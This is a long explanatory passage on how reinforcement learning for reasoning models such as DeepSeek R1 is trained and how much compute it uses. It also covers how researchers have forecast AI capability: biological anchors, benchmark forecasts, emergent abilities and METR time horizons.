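The timing is weaker evidence than it seems, because "wait" became frequent after about 8,000 updates and DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at update 8,200. DeepSeek says this change caused a jump in both accuracy and length. The pre-training text also contained many worked solutions, including some by OpenAI's models that people had posted online. R1-Zero may therefore have learned from that text to check its work.

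### The order of the stages

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, so DeepSeek brought back supervised fine-tuning for R1, the version meant for users, and alternated it with reinforcement learning. The table gives scores after each stage. IFEval measures how well a model follows instructions about format, and AlpacaEval 2.0 measures how often a judge model prefers the tested model's answers on open-ended tasks.

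| Training | AIME | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, for comparison | 77.9 | 46.6 | 24.7 |
| Fine-tuning on thousands of readable solutions | 59.0 | 71.7 | 50.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks | 74.0 | 72.0 | 55.8 |
| Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks and general requests | 79.8 | 83.3 | 87.6 |

The small set of readable solutions made the model better at following instructions but much worse than R1-Zero at mathematics. The next stage recovered most of the loss. The last stage, which added rewards for helpfulness and safety, mainly improved answers to open-ended requests.

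Models wrote most of the 800,000 fine-tuning examples. For about 600,000 of them, DeepSeek had the model from the previous stage solve problems several times and kept only the correct solutions, which is called rejection sampling. The other 200,000 covered tasks such as writing and translation. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, a 2024 survey that has since been updated, describes DeepSeek as fine-tuning the model from the previous stage. DeepSeek states in its appendix that it instead started again from the pre-trained model, so the earlier reinforcement learning affected R1 only through the solutions that the previous stage's model had produced.

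Many developers now add a stage called mid-training between pre-training and fine-tuning. The model keeps predicting the next token, but on a smaller, more carefully chosen mixture of data, typically with more mathematics, code and worked solutions. This resembles the middle stage of ULMFiT, which continued next-word prediction on text from the target domain before using any labels. A typical sequence is pre-training, mid-training, supervised fine-tuning and one or more rounds of reinforcement learning.

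Mid-training and reinforcement learning share a compute budget. *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) compares them at equal compute, and *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) tests whether they need to be separate. On tasks like those in training, models trained in separate stages sometimes did better at medium budgets, while a single procedure that combined the stages did better at small and large ones. On less familiar tasks, the single procedure did better at almost every budget. The division into stages may therefore be partly a matter of convenience.

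### How much compute reinforcement learning uses

R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took about 101,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips, which would cost about $200,000 to rent. Khatri and colleagues put this at 3.75% of the compute for pre-training. Measured in operations, the share was probably smaller, because generating text one token at a time leaves much of a chip idle. Epoch AI assumes that reinforcement learning uses 5% to 20% of a chip's peak speed, compared with 15% to 35% for pre-training. With a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, that gives:

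reinforcement learning: 101,000 × 3,600 seconds × 9.89 × 10^14 × (5% to 20%) ≈ 1.8 to 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP

pre-training: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so the calculation counts 37 billion. On these figures, reinforcement learning took between 0.5% and 2.2% as much compute as pre-training, about the same share as for InstructGPT. The amount of reinforcement learning compute was 3 to 14 times larger than for InstructGPT, where most of it went to extra pre-training text.

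Reinforcement learning's share of training compute then grew quickly. Khatri and colleagues report that compute for reinforcement learning rose more than tenfold from o1 to its successor o3, and by a similar factor from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the philosopher Toby Ord cites a chart from Grok 4's launch that shows about equal compute for reinforcement learning and pre-training. A company's launch chart is limited evidence. In October 2025, Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that level.

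### Why GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5

Each generation of GPT before GPT-5 used roughly 100 times as much training compute as the one before it. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pre-training to continue that pattern. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) concludes that GPT-5, released in August 2025, instead used less training compute than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year.

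Epoch AI's explanation starts from how little developers had been spending on post-training, meaning everything after pre-training. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training. With the methods behind reasoning models such as o1, tripling the small part improved a model at least as much as tripling the large part. Epoch AI estimates that these methods could replace about nine tenths of pre-training compute, and illustrates the saving with round numbers:

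older methods: $200 million pre-training + $2 million post-training

reasoning methods: $20 million pre-training + $2 million post-training, for the same performance

The tenfold saving is a rough estimate from limited data and depends on the benchmark. It doesn't explain why OpenAI did not apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that doing so would have required more experiments, training tasks and time than OpenAI had, with competitors such as Anthropic ahead in coding. The estimate covers only the final training run, and OpenAI's total spending on research compute probably still rose.

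This saving was possible only while post-training used little compute. Epoch AI cited an estimate that post-training compute could grow tenfold every four months, and expected that pace to last little more than a year. It therefore predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5.

### How performance grows with reinforcement learning

Pre-training has scaling laws that predict a model's loss, but reinforcement learning had nothing comparable until recently. Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours looking for one. They trained models on mathematics problems and measured the pass rate, the share of correct attempts, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. It followed an S-shaped curve:

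pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

R₀ is the pass rate at the start, A is the ceiling, C is the compute used so far, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its possible gain. B sets the steepness of the curve. When B is 2, the model has made 10% of the gain at a third of C_mid and 90% at three times C_mid, so most of the improvement comes within a ninefold increase in compute.

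For their largest run, the researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of training a model with 8 billion parameters. The curve correctly predicted the pass rate up to 100,000 hours. Some choices, such as the loss function and batch size, changed the ceiling on the pass rate, while others mostly changed how fast the model approached it. Longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. A larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter model's final result with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute.

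The ceiling applies to a particular model, method and set of problems, not to reinforcement learning in general. The test problems also came from the same collection as the training problems, and the researchers did not fully study how well the gains carry over to other tasks.

Ord reached a more pessimistic conclusion from OpenAI's charts of o1 and o3. Using 100 times as much compute on each answer raised accuracy on the AIME from about 20% to 80%, while using 100 times as much for reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% would take 10,000 times as much compute for reinforcement learning. Developers could make such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training, but once it uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5.

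Ord combines these slopes with estimates of how training and thinking time trade off. He calculates that an improvement like that from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning, which is far more than anyone could afford.

Epoch AI's reply to Ord, *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, agrees that giving a model more time to think is often the cheaper way to solve a task it can already solve. But it argues that Ord's data are limited and that reinforcement learning has probably become more efficient since o1 and o3. Khatri and colleagues found large differences between methods, which supports this objection. The million-fold figure is therefore best read as an extrapolation from one company's early methods.

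Other studies ask how to divide a fixed budget.

- *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that the best share for reinforcement learning rises with the budget, from about 20% for models with 50 million parameters to 28% for models with 680 million. Performance changes little near the best share.
- *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) studies a simplified mathematical model of training. The best share for reinforcement learning rises at first and then falls as the budget grows, and pre-training always gets the most.
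- Wilhelm (2026), in *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?*, divides the reinforcement-learning budget itself into generating answers, updating the model and scoring. A larger model makes every token more expensive, so the same budget buys fewer attempts and updates.

The first two results do not necessarily conflict, because the experiments may cover only the rising part of the curve. Both involve systems far smaller than current assistants, so neither shows whether Grok 4's equal split was a good choice.

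### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Reinforcement learning can only reward answers that a model sometimes produces. Researchers disagree about whether this limits it to making a pre-trained model more reliable or whether it can also give the model new abilities.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after training with verifiable rewards. It gives each model many attempts at each problem and counts how many problems the model solves at least once. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models caught up or overtook them with many. The range of problems that the trained models could solve often narrowed as training went on, and the original models could already have produced the trained models' solutions. Distillation, which fine-tunes a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend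 the range of problems it could solve.

Counting problems solved at least once favors the original model. A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts, but this is of little use to someone who cannot tell which attempt is right. Raising the 2% chance to 80% is a large practical improvement, even if it adds nothing by this measure. The measure also counts lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time.

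Some evidence suggests that reinforcement learning can also give models new abilities. In the ProRL study, which Khatri and colleagues summarise, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 GPU-hours on a mixture of reasoning tasks and found solution strategies beyond those of the original model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the same claim for training on a curriculum, an ordered series of tasks. Epoch AI also argues that reinforcement learning lets models do tasks they previously could not do with any amount of thinking time.

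Both sets of results could follow from the way GRPO calculates its updates. A problem that the model never solves has no effect on training. But practice on easier problems may raise the model's chance of solving a harder one from almost zero to one in a hundred, and the harder problem then begins to affect training. A short run would mostly strengthen what the model could already do, while a long run with well-chosen tasks could take it further beyond those abilities. AlphaGo Zero, which began with random moves, shows that reinforcement learning can build a skill almost from nothing with enough practice.

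The evidence from runs as small as R1-Zero's fits well with the view that training draws out abilities the model already has. DeepSeek attributes part of its success to pre-training text full of mathematics and code, which let the model produce plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. There is much less support for the stronger claim that the pre-trained model sets a permanent limit.

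### What counts as a training example now

From AlexNet to GPT-3, the compute needed to train a given model depended mostly on the size of the dataset and the number of passes through it. In reinforcement learning, the dataset is a list of tasks, and the model writes the text it learns from. R1-Zero was trained for 10,400 updates with 512 answers each, or 5.3 million answers in total. DeepSeek lists about 80,000 checkable questions, which would mean about 67 answers to each. But it also says that training lasted 1.6 epochs, which implies 208,000 questions and about 26 answers to each. The number of training examples could therefore be 80,000, 208,000 or 5.3 million, depending on the source and on whether questions or answers are counted, and each answer could contain thousands of tokens.

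These examples provide little information for the computation they require. A right-or-wrong reward gives at most one bit for a whole attempt, while 10,000 tokens of ordinary text contain about 29,000 bits that GPT-3 could not predict, according to the earlier estimate. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning provides less than a ten-thousandth as much information per operation as next-token prediction.

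The rule of six operations per parameter per token also needs changing. Generating a token takes about two operations per parameter, and learning from it takes six more:

compute for reinforcement learning ≈ 8 × parameters × tokens generated + the cost of scoring

This assumes the model learns from each answer once. Developers rarely publish the number of tokens generated, so outsiders rely on GPU-hours and uncertain utilisation figures.

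The boundary between one model's training and another's has also become less clear. R1's own training took 41,000 GPU-hours, and producing its fine-tuning data took another 5,000. But its first readable solutions were rewritten versions of R1-Zero's, and training R1-Zero had taken 101,000. R1's total is therefore 41,000 GPU-hours, or 147,000 if the fine-tuning data and R1-Zero are included. Epoch AI raises the same question about small models that learn from text written by larger ones, whose pre-training may have taken far more compute than the small model's entire training.

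## 2018–2026: Forecasting capability from the growth of inputs

Trends in compute and data can be used to forecast what AI will be able to do only if both keep growing at a known rate, the loss falls with that growth as the scaling formulas predict, and a lower loss brings a particular ability, such as writing working programs.

The second step, predicting loss from inputs, has the best record. Loss followed nearly the same power law from Kaplan and colleagues' small models to GPT-3. Inputs themselves have grown less regularly. Compute stopped doubling every 3.4 months almost as soon as OpenAI had measured that rate. The third step, predicting capability from loss, has the least evidence behind it, as GPT-3's unexpected success at three-digit addition showed.

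### The biological anchors report

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra tried to get around the last two steps by comparing AI with the human brain. Her employer Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds work on AI safety, had asked her when human-level AI would arrive, according to Astral Codex Ten's 2022 review, *Biological Anchors*. Her draft report, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, forecasts the arrival of transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In a 2021 interview, AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Cotra expressed this as economic growth about ten times faster than today's.

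The brain shows that general intelligence is possible, so the computation that went into producing a brain might indicate how much training a machine needs. It is unclear which computation to count, so Cotra used six possible answers, called anchors, and gave each a weight. The figures below come from Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* and assume the training methods of 2020.

| Anchor | Median training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-3 | Weight |
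|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime: a brain from birth to age 32 | 10^28 | 30,000 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon | 10^32 | 300 million | 15% |
| Genome: as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 3 billion | 10% |
| Neural network, medium horizon | 3 × 10^34 | 100 billion | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon | 10^37 | 30 trillion | 20% |
| Evolution: all nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 300 quadrillion | 10% |

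The remaining 10% covers the possibility that all six are far too low.

For the evolution anchor, Cotra assumed about 10^21 animals alive at any time, each with the computing power of a nematode worm. The neural network anchors carry most of the weight, and they work like this:

training compute ≈ operations per subjective second × subjective seconds per data point × number of data points

A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a person processes in one second, which for a language model is three to four words. Cotra assumed the model would perform about as many operations in a subjective second as a brain does in one second. She took the number of data points from scaling laws based largely on work by Kaplan and colleagues.

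The middle factor, the effective horizon length, is the amount of data needed to tell whether a change to the model made it better or worse. For next-word prediction, this is about one subjective second. A model that had to learn from the results of month-long projects might need a month of experience, or 2.6 million seconds, to evaluate each change. Cotra considered horizons from one second to a billion seconds (32 years) and called the horizon length the largest uncertainty in the report. Each successive neural network anchor has a horizon a thousand times longer and a median requirement about 300 times larger.

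The other half of the model asks when someone could afford such a run. Cotra assumed that a dollar bought 10^17 operations in 2020, so training at the medium-horizon anchor would have cost 3 × 10^17 dollars, over 3,000 times the world's annual output. She expected the price of computation to halve every 2.5 years and better algorithms to halve the amount needed every two to three years. Spending on the largest run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's output. For the United States in 2020, that ceiling was about $200 billion. A simplified version of the calculation for the medium-horizon anchor, with 2.5 years for both halvings, is:

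3 × 10^17 dollars ÷ 2 × 10^11 dollars = 1.5 million ≈ 2^20.5

20.5 halvings ÷ 0.8 halvings a year ≈ 26 years, or about 2046

With all the anchors combined, the model gave an 8% probability of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050 to avoid suggesting too much precision. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists her report's alternative medians as 2090 with conservative assumptions and 2040 with aggressive ones.

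In *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), Cotra warned that many of the draft's numbers were still in flux and that it might contain errors. She thought the model overstated the chance of transformative AI in the next few years, when data, testing or regulation could hold it back even if the compute was affordable. She thought the model understated the chance in later decades, because researchers would probably have found other ways to build it by then.

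### Objections to the anchors

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, rejected the whole approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021). He argued that the hardware needed for human-level AI depends on how much people know about building it, and that this can't be estimated from biology. As an example, he pointed out that a brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when computers can draw 20 watts. He thought comparing numbers of operations was no better, because brains and AI systems use operations in very different ways.

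In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, defended a weaker use of the report, which was to limit the range of plausible dates. He argued that if one very expensive route to transformative AI becomes affordable by a certain year, somebody will probably have taken that route or found a cheaper one by then. This is an adequate reply to Yudkowsky only if the expensive route works, which he doubted. He suspected that a scaled-up GPT would stop improving not far beyond GPT-3.

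In *Roodman's thoughts on biological anchors*, the economist David Roodman objected mainly to the report's "ecumenical" approach, which averages anchors that differ by a factor of 10^13 and rest on incompatible ideas of what training is. But Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) reports that the highest and lowest anchors cancel out, and that keeping only the anchor for a brain-sized model with a horizon of hours to days barely changes the result.

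The most useful objection came from nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer on language models, who thought the complicated structure of Cotra's model hid how much it depended on one or two rough guesses. He mainly criticized its treatment of Moore's law, but he also pointed out that its forecast of algorithmic progress relied on a single study of image classifiers. Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model.

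### Why the date moved

Cotra revised her forecast after two years. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), she gave transformative AI a 15% probability by 2030 and 35% by 2036, with a median of about 2040. She had originally imagined a model that could do almost any job a person can do remotely, especially in science. Her most important reason for the change was that she now thought a model able to automate most AI research would be enough, because it would speed up the work on everything else.

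This also made short horizons more plausible. She had expected transformative models to need the ability to learn difficult new skills quickly, which might require very long training tasks. Programming offers plentiful data and quick feedback, so a model trained on short tasks might automate AI research without that ability. She also corrected her starting point, because a dollar in 2020 bought nearly ten times as many operations as she had assumed.

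The 2026 retrospective attributes most of the original error to underestimating algorithmic progress. It draws on a 2025 assessment by John Crox, who compared Cotra's model and a 2023 successor by Tom Davidson with Epoch AI's data. The two models had projected that effective compute, the amount of computation multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, would grow 3.6-fold a year, but Crox found that it grew 10.7-fold. The amount of computation itself grew 3.6-fold a year, and algorithmic efficiency grew 3.0-fold, compared with the about 1.3-fold that Cotra had assumed.

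The effect on the date is large. GPT-3 and the medium-horizon anchor are a factor of about 10^11 apart:

at 3.6 times a year: ln(10^11) ÷ ln(3.6) ≈ 20 years, or 2040

at 10.7 times a year: ln(10^11) ÷ ln(10.7) ≈ 11 years, or 2031

The original median was later than 2040 partly because the assumed growth slows after 2025, when the doubling times in Cotra's report combine to growth of only about 2.5 times a year. When Crox put the measured rates into Davidson's model, its median moved from 2043 to 2030.

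Cotra had started from the 16-month halving time for matching AlexNet but assumed slower progress, because she reasoned that researchers could improve faster on a narrow test than on a broad, ill-defined goal. Later work found the opposite pattern, with slow gains on easy tasks such as AlexNet's and faster ones at the frontier. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, had made a related criticism in 2022. He argued that the model gave too little probability to early dates because it used single values for the rates at which prices fall and algorithms improve.

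The revised date still depends on the anchors, none of which experience has confirmed. Astral Codex Ten argues that the short-horizon anchor has failed, because models already do tasks that take people seconds or even hours. But the length of the tasks a model can do differs from the length of the tasks it trained on. If models trained largely on next-token prediction can finish hours of work, short-horizon training has worked better than the report expected, which supports Cotra's revision.

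### The scaling hypothesis and its sceptics

Many people who expected fast progress relied on GPT-3 itself as evidence and ignored comparisons with the brain. The writer Gwern Branwen set out this view in *Scaling hypothesis* (2020), soon after GPT-3's release. Branwen argued that intelligence results from applying simple neural units and learning algorithms to varied experience on a large enough scale, without special design for each ability. In this view, larger models trained on harder and more varied data have to learn the real patterns, while small models learn superficial ones.

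The hypothesis predicted that loss would keep falling and new abilities would keep appearing. In a follow-up, *Scaling hypothesis revisited*, Branwen listed the large models that other companies had built since GPT-3 and wrote that "the curves have not bent". He added that these companies had mostly caught up with GPT-3, but nobody had yet trained a model a hundred times larger than GPT-3, which was itself a hundred times larger than GPT-2. He attributed this to a lack of belief in scaling. Companies eventually paid for far larger training runs, such as Grok 4's.

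Nostalgebraist argued the opposite in *larger language models may disappoint you* (2021). He expected people to make wonderful things with larger models, but he didn't think the models would be "smart" in any way that GPT-2 was not. He thought they would more often produce text that looked like abstract reasoning, but that this ability would remain weak compared with their others and achieve little.

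The prediction about smartness is hard to check because the post did not tie it to a measurement. The prediction about reasoning was wrong about what AI systems would do. OpenAI's o1 did well on the AIME mathematics exam in 2024, and reasoning became one of the main strengths of new models. The prediction holds up better as a claim about larger text predictors. GPT-4o, which OpenAI had not trained to reason at length, solved few of the exam's problems, and most of o1's advantage came from reinforcement learning.

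Yudkowsky's suspicion about a limit near GPT-3 has also not been directly tested. Systems have passed GPT-4 by a wide margin, but developers changed the training method along the way rather than simply scaling GPT-3's design up to the size of a brain. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) notes that GPT-5 probably did not use a much better pre-trained model, and treats this as some evidence that OpenAI expected less from further pre-training than from reinforcement learning. The scaling hypothesis was right about the direction of progress, though "scale" now includes computation spent in ways that the 2020 formulas did not cover.

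### Forecasts with a score

Forecasts of benchmark scores are easier to check than arguments of this kind. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts on four benchmarks from the company Hypermind, with $5,000 in prizes for each forecasting question. The benchmarks included MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the best model then scored about 7%, and MMLU, a set of exam questions on 57 subjects.

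The forecasters' median prediction for June 2022 was 12.7% on MATH and 57.1% on MMLU. The results were 50.3% and 67.5%. The forecasters had predicted 52% on MATH for 2025, so progress they expected to take four years took one. Steinhardt wrote in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023) that the results were in the far right tail of the forecast distributions, and that he and other experts he had talked to had also expected less. Progress was slower than forecast only on the benchmark for resistance to deliberately misleading images.

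Google's Minerva held the record on MATH. *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (Lewkowycz, Andreassen and colleagues, 2022) describes how Minerva was built from PaLM, which was trained with eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

| System | Score on MATH |
|---|---|
| PaLM, 540 billion parameters | 8.8% |
| The same model after further training on mathematical and scientific text | 33.6% |
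| The same, taking the most common of many answers | 50.3% |

PaLM alone scored below the forecast of 12.7%. A forecaster who had known exactly how much compute Google would use could still have missed the result, because nearly all of the gain came from better-chosen data and generating many answers.

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022 with AI experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records on other questions. *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scored the early results. Both groups had underestimated AI progress, though the experts did better. Across four AI questions, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7% and experts 24.6%. One question was when an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Systems reached that standard in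 July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

A later survey came much closer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives these median forecasts and results for the year:

| Benchmark | At the time of the forecast | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
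| SWE-Bench Verified, faults in real software | 55.0% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, security competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2.0% | 40% | 40.7% |

OpenAI's o3 had just raised some of the starting values, taking FrontierMath to 24% and SWE-Bench Verified to 71.7%. Even so, two forecasts were nearly exact, and the errors included both overestimates and underestimates.

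The one overestimate may be partly due to faulty tests in the benchmark. Epoch AI's page *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) describes an OpenAI audit of 138 of the 500 problems, which found that at least 59.4% of those audited had tests that reject correct solutions. That is about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set. Unless it passed the faulty tests by luck or memory, a system that always wrote correct code could therefore have scored at most 84%, below the forecast of 88%.

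Five related benchmarks over a single year are not much evidence that forecasters have solved the problem, because a year of generally fast or slow progress would move all the scores together. The participants also made their twelve-month forecasts from recent scores, so they did not need to predict an ability from compute alone.

### Sudden abilities and the choice of metric

GPT-3's arithmetic scores were among many that stayed near zero or near chance as models grew, then rose quickly. Wei, Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. The threshold for one model family was also a poor guide to the threshold for another. Few-shot arithmetic rose above chance at about 2 ×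 10^22 FLOP in the GPT-3 family, but at about 10^23 in LaMDA, a family of Google models.

WiC, the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 had scored no better than guessing, was another example. PaLM scored above chance on it with 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Before that, larger training runs had not helped, up to about 5 × 10^23 FLOP, and a reasonable observer might have concluded that this kind of model could not do the task.

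Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the suddenness usually comes from the way researchers keep score. Suppose an answer has 50 tokens and counts only if all of them are right. If errors are independent, a model that gets 99% of tokens right succeeds this often:

0.99^50 ≈ 60.5%

At 90% per token, the success rate is 0.5%. The next table assumes that ten times the compute always halves the error per token.

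| Compute | Error per token | Tokens right out of 50 | Whole answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 40 | 0.001% |
| 10 | 10% | 45 | 0.5% |
| 100 | 5% | 47.5 | 7.7% |
| 1,000 | 2.5% | 48.8 | 28% |
| 10,000 | 1.25% | 49.4 | 53% |
| 100,000 | 0.625% | 49.7 | 73% |

The number of correct tokens rises smoothly from the start, while the share of correct answers makes the ability seem to appear only after the second or third row. A small test strengthens this effect, because a model that solves one problem in a thousand has a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 problems.

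Schaeffer and colleagues rescored the GPT-3 family's arithmetic answers by how many digits would have to change to make them correct, and the sudden rise became gradual. They found that more than 92% of the apparent emergent abilities in the BIG-bench tests occurred under two metrics, exact match and a multiple-choice score that gives credit only if the right option is the most probable. They also produced sudden "abilities" in image networks by choosing metrics that gave credit only past a similar threshold.

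This is good evidence that many of the jumps do not reflect a sudden change inside the model. Wei and colleagues had themselves found that loss on several of the tasks improved while accuracy was still at chance. But the evidence is less helpful for predicting abilities. A program with one wrong token may not run, so for many uses the all-or-nothing score is the one that matters, and forecasters still have to predict when it will rise.

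The calculation also assumes that errors are independent. A model could also average 99% per token by getting 49 of 50 tokens right every time and the last one right half the time, perhaps because that token is a digit that needs a carry. The whole answer is then right 50% of the time, and further progress depends entirely on one token that hardly affects the average loss. The average can therefore improve smoothly even if accuracy rises steeply on the tokens that decide whether an answer is right.

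### Predicting GPT-4

OpenAI made the best-known attempt to forecast an ability before a large run had finished. Its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two predictions. For the loss, OpenAI trained smaller models with the same methods and fitted a power law with a floor:

loss = a × C^b + c

Here C is the training compute, b is negative, and c is the floor. The smaller runs used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after GPT-4's training began, and it matched the final loss on a collection of the company's own code that was not in the training data.

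The other prediction concerned HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that a program checks by running the model's code. OpenAI used models with up to a thousandth of GPT-4's compute and the following relation:

average of −ln(pass rate) = α × C^−k

The logarithm turns a curve that looks sudden into one that a forecaster can extend. Take an invented problem on which a small model passes 1% of the time, and suppose that ten times the compute halves the left-hand side:

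| Compute | −ln(pass rate) | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.61 | 1% |
| 10 | 2.30 | 10% |
| 100 | 1.15 | 32% |
| 1,000 | 0.58 | 56% |

The prediction was accurate for the group of problems that OpenAI showed in its report and almost as accurate for the other groups, except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

The method needs small models that sometimes succeed. If a model never solves a problem, the logarithm of its pass rate is infinite and can't be used to fit a curve, so OpenAI left out the 15 hardest problems. The forecast also applied to only one kind of task, with training methods held fixed. On a task called hindsight neglect, which tests whether a model can judge a bet without being misled by its outcome, earlier models had done worse as they grew. GPT-4 reversed the trend, which OpenAI cited as an example of an ability that remains hard to predict. Outsiders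 could not repeat the fits because the report gave compute only as a fraction of GPT-4's.

### Capability indices and time horizons

Reinforcement learning has since made the loss on ordinary text a less reliable predictor of what a finished model can do. Many forecasters therefore skip the first two steps and extend trends in capability itself. This requires a scale that can still measure improvement after models reach 100% on a test.

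Epoch AI's Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks. It assumes that each model has a capability and each benchmark a difficulty, and fits both to the published scores:

predicted score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty))

σ is the S-shaped function that turned score gaps into probabilities in InstructGPT's reward model. Models that never took the same test can be compared through others that overlap with both. The units are arbitrary, so a gain of ten points has no direct meaning in terms of work done.

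According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the highest score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for o1 in December 2024. GPT-5 reached 150 in August 2025, and Epoch AI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a score of 167 for that model in September 2026. After April 2024, the highest score rose by roughly 15 points a year, about 90% faster than before.

Training compute does not explain this acceleration by itself, because it grew at a fairly steady rate throughout. GPT-5 raised the record although it probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. The acceleration coincides with the arrival of reasoning models, which is circumstantial evidence that new methods caused it. In early 2026, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) revised its author's forecast for the year from slightly slower progress than in 2025 to considerably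 faster. Between GPT-5 and GPT-6 Astra the index rose by about 16 points a year, close to the existing trend, so it does not yet show the predicted speedup.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a scale with a plainer meaning. Its researchers record how long skilled people take over a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then let AI systems try them. They fit this curve to each system's results:

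probability of success = σ(slope × (log₂ horizon − log₂ human time))

When a task takes people as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and the system has a 50% chance of success. The 50% horizon therefore measures task difficulty by how long people take. The system may finish much faster or slower.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) estimated time horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon doubled every 196 days across all models since 2019, but every 89 days among models since 2024. In March, METR corrected its modelling, which lowered recent estimates by up to 20%. Later estimates by other groups put the doubling time at about four months.

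From GPT-4 to GPT-5, the horizon doubled about six times in 29 months, or about every five months, which is close to the doubling time of training compute. This is weak evidence that one causes the other, because any two quantities that grow exponentially will be correlated on a logarithmic scale. The horizon measured for Claude Mythos Preview was at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) describes measurements beyond that length as unreliable with METR's current tasks, so the newest models may have continued the trend, risen above it or fallen below it.

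A horizon also depends on the kind of task and the success rate required. The 2026 Redwood Research post reports that AI systems can often complete very large software tasks when the results are easy to verify. The same systems could have a far shorter horizon on work whose quality is hard to judge.

### How far forecasts diverge in 2026

Small differences in the assumed trend lead to quite different dates. After GPT-5, the Redwood Research author extended a 170-day doubling time until systems could do month-long tasks with 80% reliability, and arrived at about four years:

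4 years ÷ 170 days ≈ 8.6 doublings

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute measured a doubling time of 4.2 months for the 80% horizon. At that rate, the same number of doublings takes three years, which moves the date from the middle of 2029 to the middle of 2028. The author was not confident about extending the trend for so long. Growth in compute will probably begin to slow near the end of that period, which could slow the trend, but AI systems that speed up AI research could accelerate it.

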